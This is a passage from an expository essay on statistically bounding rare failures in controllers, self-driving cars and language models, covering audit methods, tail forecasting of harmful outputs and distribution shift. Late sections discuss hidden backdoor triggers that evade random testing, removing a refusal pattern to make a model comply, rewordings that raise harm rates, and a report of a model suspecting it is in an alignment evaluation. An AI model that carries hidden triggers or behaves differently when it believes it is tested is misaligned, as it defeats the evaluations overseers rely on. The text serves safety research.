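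Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 that has a system to steer it away from the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the specification was that its altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 tests per run, and compared it with random testing.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a violation | Random-testing runs that found one | Lowest altitude Part-X found (feet) | Estimated violating share |
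|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.5 | 0.069% |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.45 | 4.9 in a million |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | −0.04 | 3.3 in a million |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | +0.06 | 3.1 in a million |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | +11.6 | 4 in a billion |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | +61.7 | 0 |

*Negative altitudes mean that the aircraft hit the ground.*

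In the row for 2,338.5 feet, no run found a violation, but one came within an inch of the ground, and Part-X still estimated that about three inputs in a million might violate the specification. The lowest altitude rises almost foot for foot with the starting altitude, which suggests that violations stop at a starting altitude of about 2,338.45 feet. The estimate was therefore probably a little too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

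Pedrielli and colleagues write that users can interpret this share as the probability that a violating input exists. That confuses the existence claim with the rate claim. At 2,300 feet, the share is 0.069%, but every run found a violation, so violations certainly exist.

### How much Part-X proves

Part-X also comes with proved limits on how much of the space it wrongly labels safe. They rest on a formula for a single region. With n tests, and a probability of at least 1 − α,

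share wrongly labelled ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n

where P is a probability from the model and can't exceed 1. Even with the most favourable value, P = 1, and all 5,000 tests in one region, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.42%. That is seven times looser than the rule of three gives for 5,000 random tests. With 40 tests in a region, it is 28%. The estimates of a few in a million come from the fitted surrogates, and these proofs don't support anything so precise.

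The proofs also assume that the score is smooth within each part of the space, that the first model fits its own data well, and that the user knows the settings that control how quickly the score varies. In practice, the method estimates at least one of those settings from the tests. The formula comes from a theorem about randomly drawn samples, but Part-X chooses many of its tests by search, so it's doubtful that the limit holds exactly as stated.

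The method also needs many more tests as the number of inputs grows. The F-16 example has three inputs. If the company described a drive by the lead car's speed at ten moments, halving each of the ten ranges once would produce 1,024 regions. At 40 tests per region, as in the F-16 experiment, the company would need about 41,000 tests for this first round alone. Pedrielli and colleagues leave larger numbers of inputs to future work.

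### A confidence score for unsuccessful searches

Zhang and Arcaini (2021), in *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification*, estimate confidence that a system has no violations after a search has found none. They fit a Gaussian process to the inputs and scores from the search, then look for the inputs where it predicts the lowest scores. They use the probability that the scores at all of those inputs are positive as their measure of confidence.

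For example, suppose the surrogate's lowest prediction is a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the true score at that input is positive is 97.7%. If a second, unrelated input has the same prediction, the probability that both true scores are positive is 95.5%.

The measure should rise as clean tests accumulate, and it should be higher for a system that meets its specification by a wide margin than for one that barely meets it. Zhang and Arcaini tested both properties by experiment but did not prove them. A single surprising score can change the whole surrogate, so confidence can fall after another clean test. Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues later based a measure on how thoroughly the tests explore the input space and how closely they examine areas with low scores (*A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*).

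Part-X and Zhang and Arcaini's measure are both Bayesian. They use a Gaussian process as a prior over possible score functions, so the resulting confidence is only as good as that prior. For example, all 81 tests of the three-neuron controller gave a score of exactly +3. A Gaussian process fitted to these results predicts +3 everywhere with no uncertainty. Zhang and Arcaini's measure would then wrongly give a confidence of practically 100%, and Part-X would wrongly label the whole range safe.

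Checking the surrogate against held-out tests wouldn't help here, because it would predict every one perfectly. Pedrielli and colleagues' smoothness assumption also holds, since the score consists of a few straight pieces, but this case violates the assumption that the user already knows how quickly the score can vary. An engineer may have a good idea of this for a physical system such as an aircraft, but usually not for a large network. For a large network, the surrogate is therefore more useful for deciding where to test next than for deciding when to stop.

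### Two hypotheses about an audit

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a method for audits of language models and other AI systems, in which checking each answer is expensive and an auditor may examine only a few dozen. The auditor repeatedly picks a group of inputs that looks weak, draws one input at random from that group, and scores the system's answer. The aim is to find a failure mode, defined as a group that makes up at least 5% of all inputs and on which the system's accuracy is below some threshold, such as 85%. The method tests two hypotheses at once:

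- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m tests, the auditor will have settled on groups that are failure modes.

The audit has found a failure mode if it rejects the model's hypothesis, and the system has passed this particular audit if the auditor's hypothesis is rejected instead.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit stops when either score reaches 20. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the system's accuracy on the chosen group is 50%. Each wrong answer multiplies the score against the model's hypothesis by 0.50/0.15, or about 3.3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59. If the accuracy is 50%, the score reaches 20 after about ten answers on average. The auditor can use every earlier answer to choose the next group because, if the model's hypothesis is true,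 the score is not expected to rise whichever group is chosen.

The test of the auditor's hypothesis begins at test m. If the auditor bets on an accuracy of 95%, each right answer multiplies the score by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. The score needs at least 27 right answers to reach 20, so with a budget of 40 the system can't pass before test 66.

### Why nobody can certify a pass early

The paper proves that no valid procedure can usefully certify a pass before test m. Two auditors might choose their first 39 groups in the same way, after which the first tests only failure modes and the second tests only groups on which the system does well. Their results up to test 39 have the same probabilities, so any procedure is equally likely to declare a pass by then for either auditor. A valid procedure may wrongly declare a pass in at most 5% of the first auditor's audits, so it can declare a pass by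 test 39 in at most 5% of the second's, however good the system is.

This doesn't apply to finding faults, which the audit can report as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### When passing shows that the system is robust

A pass shows that the auditor had not settled on a failure mode by test m. It shows that no failure mode exists only if the auditor would have found one. The paper calls a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups below the threshold. It proves that with such a strategy, the auditor's hypothesis becomes the exact opposite of the model's as the budget grows without limit, and in that limit a pass means that the system has no failure mode.

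One way to meet the condition is to keep sampling at random and train a model that learns, given enough data, how accurate the system is on each kind of input. But the condition concerns only what happens eventually, so a consistent strategy can still test the wrong inputs for its first 40 tests, or its first 40 million. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about an audit of 40 tests. To get that assurance, the company would need to know how often the auditor finds a failure mode within 40 tests, which is the detection probability again.

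### Results of the two main experiments

One experiment used 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The answers were simulated and were at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. In chemistry, accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst version of the system to 92–96% in the version without a failure mode. The automatic auditor wasn't given each question's subject. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict which ones the system would get wrong, and could check at most 250 answers.

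Across 100 repetitions of each version, the adaptive auditor found the failure mode much more often than auditors with a fixed plan, such as sampling equally from every subject and level. It did best when it adjusted the size of its bets and allowed for a learning period at the start. An auditor who already knew where the system was weak needed only 15 to 25 answers.

The fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode. Under the paper's definitions this is not an error, because those auditors had not settled on a failure mode. The 5% guarantee therefore does not protect against a weak auditor passing a faulty system, and the paper warns that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. When a system had no failure mode, every method usually passed it, but the better auditors took longer because they kept finding its weakest groups.

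The other experiment used a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems or drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to compare. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a threshold of 83%, it would have passed a test of average accuracy even though 11 categories fell below the threshold. Over 40 repetitions with up to 400 answers each, the adaptive auditor increasingly picked the weak categories (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). It again detected the problem more often than the fixed plans.

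Both experiments were fairly easy tests of the auditor. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the clinical answers. Both shares are much larger than the 5% minimum in the definition, so the results don't show how well the auditor would find a failure mode near that size.

The auditor also needs real inputs to sample from. If it has to write its own test cases, as people often do when they probe language models, it can't be sure that a group makes up 5% of real inputs or that its examples are typical. A pass then applies only to the kinds of input the auditor can generate.

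### Failures in less than 5% of inputs

Even a perfect auditor with an unlimited budget would not rule out serious faults in smaller groups. Suppose a system is always wrong on 0.75% of inputs and right on the rest. The worst possible group containing 5% of inputs includes all the failures, and the system's accuracy on it is exactly 85%. It therefore has no failure mode by the paper's definition, although it fails on about one in 133 inputs. A cruise controller that broke the distance rule every time the lead car braked hard on a wet road, in one of every 1,000 drives, would easily pass such an audit.

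The company could raise the threshold to 98% accuracy on every group containing at least 5% of drives. If each drive either always passes or always fails, meeting that threshold would limit the overall failure rate to 0.1%. An auditor who had found the worst 5% of drives could confirm this limit at 95% confidence with 149 clean random drives from that group, instead of the 2,995 that ordinary random testing needs. This works only if the auditor has found the right group, because 149 drives from a group without any failures would also be clean.

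## Failures too rare to appear in testing

Random testing can support a limit of one failure in 1,000 drives because it is practical to run 3,000 drives without a failure, but some systems must be far more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems, and a requirement of fewer than one failure per trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. Even if one system failed only once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

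### Ten billion hours of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, calculated how long a test of such a system would take. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate,

mean time to failure = 10 hours / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^10 hours

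A tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. Running ten copies at the same time would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years.

Those are the times needed to see a single failure. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about 30 billion hours without a failure. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior also requires billions of hours, because a system that has run for some time without failing has only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure.

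Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so it is allowed to fail on only about three inputs in 10^15. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure is again over a million years.

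Parallel computing has weakened this argument for systems that engineers can simulate cheaply. At 1,000 simulated drives per second, the cruise-controller company could run three billion drives in 35 days. If every drive passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one violation in a billion simulated drives. But few people would believe that this limit holds in real traffic, because the simulator would have to reproduce even the conditions that make one drive in a billion go wrong.

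Engineers have also tried to build very reliable systems from less reliable parts. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures were independent, the system would fail on one input in a million. But if 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, both fail on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written versions found much smaller gains than independence would predict. Measuring how often both versions fail on the same input would require the same enormous tests as before.

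### Why each repair helps less than the last

Developers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, so a system's early failures provide little evidence about its final version. A reliability growth model uses the history of failures and repairs to estimate how reliable the system has become. Littlewood and Strigini show the results of one such model for a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
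|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

*Both times are in the same units of running time.*

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because some faults cause failures more often than others. Testing finds the frequent ones first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most reliability growth models leave out.

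Butler and Finelli extrapolated this pattern for a program from an earlier experiment. The program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for a ten-hour flight. The 23rd fault would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For five other programs, finding the last fault would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data, but even if they were a thousand times too high, the shortest of these searches would take 45 years.

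### Deaths per mile for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars face a less extreme version of the problem. The RAND figure of 275 million miles without a death comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a car that is safer than human drivers will eventually be involved in a death, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the estimate requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would mean driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate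 below the human one.

Fleets are now much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Waymo (2026) compares these cars with human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes on its safety data page.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
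|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 371 | 66 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% |

*Approximate numbers of crashes in 220.6 million miles.*

This is strong evidence about injuries. Even the count of three serious crashes implies a reduction of at least about 80%, at 95% confidence, if the human figure is right. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also reports an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

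The data provide much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only two or three deaths in 220.6 million miles, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The total had reached 271 million miles by September, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate at 95% confidence would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, still slightly above the human rate. The fleet would need 435 million miles to show that it was below the human rate if there had been one death, and 578 million if there had been two.

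The human rate in this calculation is also a national average for all roads. Waymo's cars operate only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways. The mileage combines many versions of the software, so the total overstates the evidence about the current version.

Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries if the same kinds of crash cause both. But the reductions vary by type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%. Waymo has also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human drivers had caused these crashes, so the simulations can't show whether the software would cause deaths in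 ways that people don't.

### One failure in a million at a billion uses

For language models, the difficulty comes from the scale of use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, and its developer tests it on 3,000 random requests:

chance of seeing a dangerous answer in 3,000 tests = 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^3000 ≈ 0.3%

expected number of dangerous answers in a billion uses = 10^9 × 10^−6 = 1,000

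The developer's testing would almost certainly find no dangerous answers, but users would almost certainly get close to 1,000 of them. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a popular model could give that many dangerous answers very quickly. Even at a million uses a day, there would be a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer each day.

For a 95% chance of no dangerous answers in a billion uses, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 19 billion. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would have to run about 58 billion random tests with no dangerous answers. For a deployment of any size, the developer would need about 58 times as many tests as there will be uses.

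### Forecasting failures from near misses

The main reply to this argument is that a test can record more than whether the system passed. The cruise-controller company has a score for each of its 3,000 random drives, which shows how close the car came to breaking the distance rule. A score below zero is a violation. Suppose 270 drives scored below 6 metres, 90 below 5, 30 below 4 and 10 below 3. The number falls by a factor of three with each metre. If that pattern continues, the expected number of violations is 10/27, or 0.37 in 3,000 drives. The company would estimate one violation in about 8,100 drives, although it has never observed one.

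Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values, gives some justification for extrapolating from test results to rarer ones. For many distributions, the far end, or tail, approaches one of three standard shapes. Someone who knows which shape applies can fit it to the most extreme results and extend it to rarer ones. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

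Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Because a model's answers vary, a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, estimate it for every test request, and use the highest values to forecast what would happen with many more requests from the same distribution.

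Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a value s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest values. For each one, calculate the share of test requests with a value at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n requests.

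As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the highest elicitation probability is 10^−4 and the tenth highest is 10^−6. One request in 100 therefore reaches 10^−6, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 2 means that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten. The highest probability is then forecast to be 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

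A developer can also combine the forecasts for all requests to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer. This chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation, instead of the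 probability of any harmful answer.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test requests and assumes that the converted values follow a bell curve.

| Requests tested | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | factor of 105 | factor of 256 |
| 200 | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| 500 | factor of 43 | factor of 220 |
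| 1,000 | factor of 22 | factor of 210 |

*Errors in the highest elicitation probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale over all forecast sizes.*

Overall, the extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety. But the extreme-value method's average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of over 2,000 on average.

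In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated the request's elicitation probability by counting the answers that contained a key piece of dangerous information. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 10,000 requests, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. Simply using the highest probability seen in the test would have given an error of a factor of about three, so part of this accuracy came from the forecasting problem being easier. When no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

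These experiments cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and nobody can check a forecast over that range in advance without running about a billion requests. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, which would let a developer update the forecast with data from real requests and extrapolate less far.

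### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

The method needs a good estimate of each elicitation probability, and a harmful answer can take many forms besides one chosen sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured the probability directly. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them across the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

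Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, which matter a great deal when the events being measured are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The 74% may therefore be too high, although the judge's actual rate of such errors is unknown.

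Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and partly removed it, which makes the model comply more often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

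Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those harmful answers. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

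The weights vary wildly if the unsafe version differs too much from the original, so Angell and colleagues mixed the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer and the original finish it. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings. Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor usually can't use it on a commercial model.

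Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can change the risk enormously. They had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The lower estimate is very uncertain, since even 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm it. Direct sampling does support the general finding. Of 100 requests, 11 produced a harmful answer from that model within 100 attempts in their original wording, and 61 did in their most dangerous rewording.

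To predict the risk of new requests, Angell and colleagues estimated the harm probabilities for 30% of the reworded requests and used them to forecast the other 70%. If a share u of the test requests has a harm probability above some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n new requests is above it = 1 − (1 − u)^n

For u = 0.1% and n = 2,000, this gives 86%. The forecasts matched the results well, but this test was easier than Jones and colleagues'. It never extended the tail, so if no test request was above the threshold, the formula would give a probability of zero for any number of new requests. The researchers also appear to have split the rewordings at random, in which case nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. Angell and colleagues suggest combining these probability estimates with Jones and colleagues' tail fitting, which would be more useful to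 a developer.

### Failures that give no warning

Forecasts from near misses assume that the tail of the distribution continues smoothly beyond the observed results. Engineers can often rely on this assumption for a steel beam, which bends further as the load increases. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the assumption generally doesn't hold for software, where failures come from specific combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

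Language models fit this description only partly. Jones and colleagues' results are good evidence that some harmful behaviour becomes predictably more likely as the number of requests grows. But a model could also have a hidden trigger, such as a code phrase that makes it give dangerous answers, and behave normally otherwise. Suppose the phrase appears in one request in a million. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If it does, the ten highest elicitation probabilities and the forecast would be the same as for a model without the trigger, even though the trigger would cause about 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses.

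Better estimates of elicitation probabilities wouldn't solve this. Angell and colleagues' method could correctly find that every tested request is safe, because none contains the phrase. The three-neuron cruise controller has the same problem, because all 81 of its tests gave the same score and none was a near miss.

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on a model with a planted trigger, so the case against forecasting such failures rests on this argument and not on an experiment. There is better evidence about errors in the assumed shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues forecast how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a threshold that few or no test requests had reached. The extreme-value method was typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the log-normal model by about 4,500. The log-normal model's typical error grew from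 a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test requests to 11,000 with 1,000 requests, because extra data can't correct a wrong assumption about the tail.

Changes in the requests are another likely cause of failure. Jones and colleagues drew test and later requests from the same distribution and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. The rewording results suggest that such attackers could matter a lot, since trying several versions of a request can raise the risk far above that in the original test.

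A developer worried about hidden triggers could plant some and measure how often a search finds them. The company's near misses suggest that situations that gradually become more dangerous lead to about one violation in 8,100 drives. This estimate doesn't cover faults with a separate cause, so the company's upper limit for all violations together is still one in 1,000.

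## Whether results carry over to real use and to later versions

The company's limit of one violation in 1,000 drives applies to simulated drives with the version of the controller it tested. Its customers will drive in other conditions, and after the first update they will have a different controller.

### How a small mismatch changes the limit

Statisticians measure the mismatch between two distributions with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of inputs, between a set's probability under one distribution and its probability under the other. The inputs on which the controller fails are one such set, so

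failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + total variation distance

If the distance is 1%, the company's limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With 20,000 customer drives a day, that allows about 220 violations a day instead of 20. Even after 300,000 clean simulated drives, the limit for customers would be just over 1%.

The failure rate can be that high. Suppose customers tow a trailer on 1% of drives, the simulator has no trailers, and the controller always brakes too late when towing. Customers will then see a violation on one drive in 100. For the same reason, Kaur writes that a language model's clean benchmark result puts no limit on harm in use unless one assumes some link between the benchmark and real requests.

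Measuring how much the simulator differs from customer driving takes a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one customer drive in 1,000 contains something the simulator leaves out, the company would have to record 2,995 customer drives, as many as in the original test, and find nothing new in any of them. Even that wouldn't show that the simulator produces each situation as often as it occurs in customer driving.

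A mismatch matters less if the tests include everything that happens in use, only in somewhat different proportions. If no set of inputs is more than S times as probable in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most S times the rate in testing. With S = 1.1, the company's limit rises only to 0.11%, although the total variation distance could be as high as 9%. The controller in the earlier example fails when the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road, which happens on 0.1% of simulated drives and 2% of customer drives, so S is at least 20.

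### The assumptions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing of software. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions the standard states for systems that rarely have to act. A demand is an event that requires the system to act, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor.

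1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test ends in a failure.

A reactor's protection system satisfies most of these assumptions fairly easily. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) argues for independence on the grounds that operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so its software always starts from the same state. Failures are easy to detect because every simulated accident should make the reactor shut down. The first assumption takes more work, because engineers have to identify every kind of event that could require a shutdown and estimate how often each occurs.

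If the cruise-controller company treats each drive as one demand, the random version of its tests satisfies the second, fourth and fifth assumptions. The company can check the third with drives known to break the distance rule. The first is difficult to satisfy because the company doesn't know the distribution of its customers' drives.

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that the relevant annex of IEC 61508 offers guidance, not requirements, and that the main standard for aircraft software does not accept such failure rates. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose operating conditions differed from Ariane 4's, with a catastrophic effect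 on the software's behaviour.

In these examples, the first assumption fails because the 35,040 hours contain no 29 February, but later use does. The examples show that engineers can overlook a relevant condition, even one as simple as the date, but not that the calculation is wrong when the assumption holds.

### A limit for a changed distribution

Bishop and Povyakalo's 2016 method gives a limit when the proportions of different situations change. The engineer first sorts the tests into classes that don't overlap. For each class i, let nᵢ be the number of clean tests, pᵢ its share of real use, and qᵢ its unknown failure rate. Then

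failure rate in use = sum of pᵢqᵢ

probability that all tests pass ≈ e^−(sum of nᵢqᵢ)

At 95% confidence, the engineer can't rule out any combination of failure rates for which the sum of nᵢqᵢ is at most ln 20, or about 3. This 3 works like a budget. Each unit of failure rate in class i uses up nᵢ of the budget and adds pᵢ to the failure rate in use. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use:

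limit = 3 × largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

If the test proportions match real use exactly, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every class, and the formula becomes the rule of three.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, and the rarest class accounts for six of them, or 0.2%. If real use has the same proportions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of real use, and the most common class correspondingly less, the formula gives a limit of 5.1%. A more exact calculation gives 4.0%, which is 40 times the original limit for the same system and the same test results.

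A modest number of extra tests can prevent most of this increase.

| Tests | Limit if any class may be 10 percentage points more common than expected |
|---|---|
| The original 3,000 | 4.0% |
| 300 more in the rarest class | 0.23% |
| 300 more in every class | 0.10% |

*Limits at 95% confidence, assuming that every test passes.*

The company could use this method by testing every rare combination of weather, road and manoeuvre a few hundred times. But the method assumes that situations within a class have the same relative frequencies in testing and in use. If the simulated wet-road drives involve mostly gentle braking and the real ones mostly hard braking, the limit can be wrong even if the company knows exactly how often its customers drive in the rain.

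The engineer also has to know all the classes, and could forget one, such as trailers. If 1% of real use belongs to a class with no tests, all of that 1% could fail, and the limit returns to about 1.1%.

### Benchmark prompts and real user queries

People often test language models with collections of harmful requests that look quite unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the words in each text and by comparing numerical summaries of the texts produced by a neural network.

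On the first measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the user queries. On the second, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries, so testing on both still doesn't represent real use well.

These scores can't replace pᵢ/nᵢ or the total variation distance in the formulas above, because they describe how texts differ, not how often the model fails on them. Variety among the user queries may also explain part of the gap, since a question about cooking has little in common with most other questions, whether or not they come from a benchmark.

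Kaur acknowledges a more important limit of the comparison. The user queries represent ordinary traffic, while the benchmarks imitate people trying to cause harm, so a benchmark could differ greatly from the queries and still closely resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

Developers have reason to measure failure rates separately for ordinary queries and attacks. Suppose attackers send one request in 1,000 and succeed every time. In a billion requests, they would get a million harmful answers. This would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so a test on ordinary queries could easily miss the problem.

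### Systems that react to being tested

A test can also fail to represent real use because the system responds to signs that it is a test. A learned controller might do this without recognising the test, for example if it brakes more reliably when sensor readings are as smooth as a simulator's. Language models can also reason about whether someone is evaluating them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in nearly all cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

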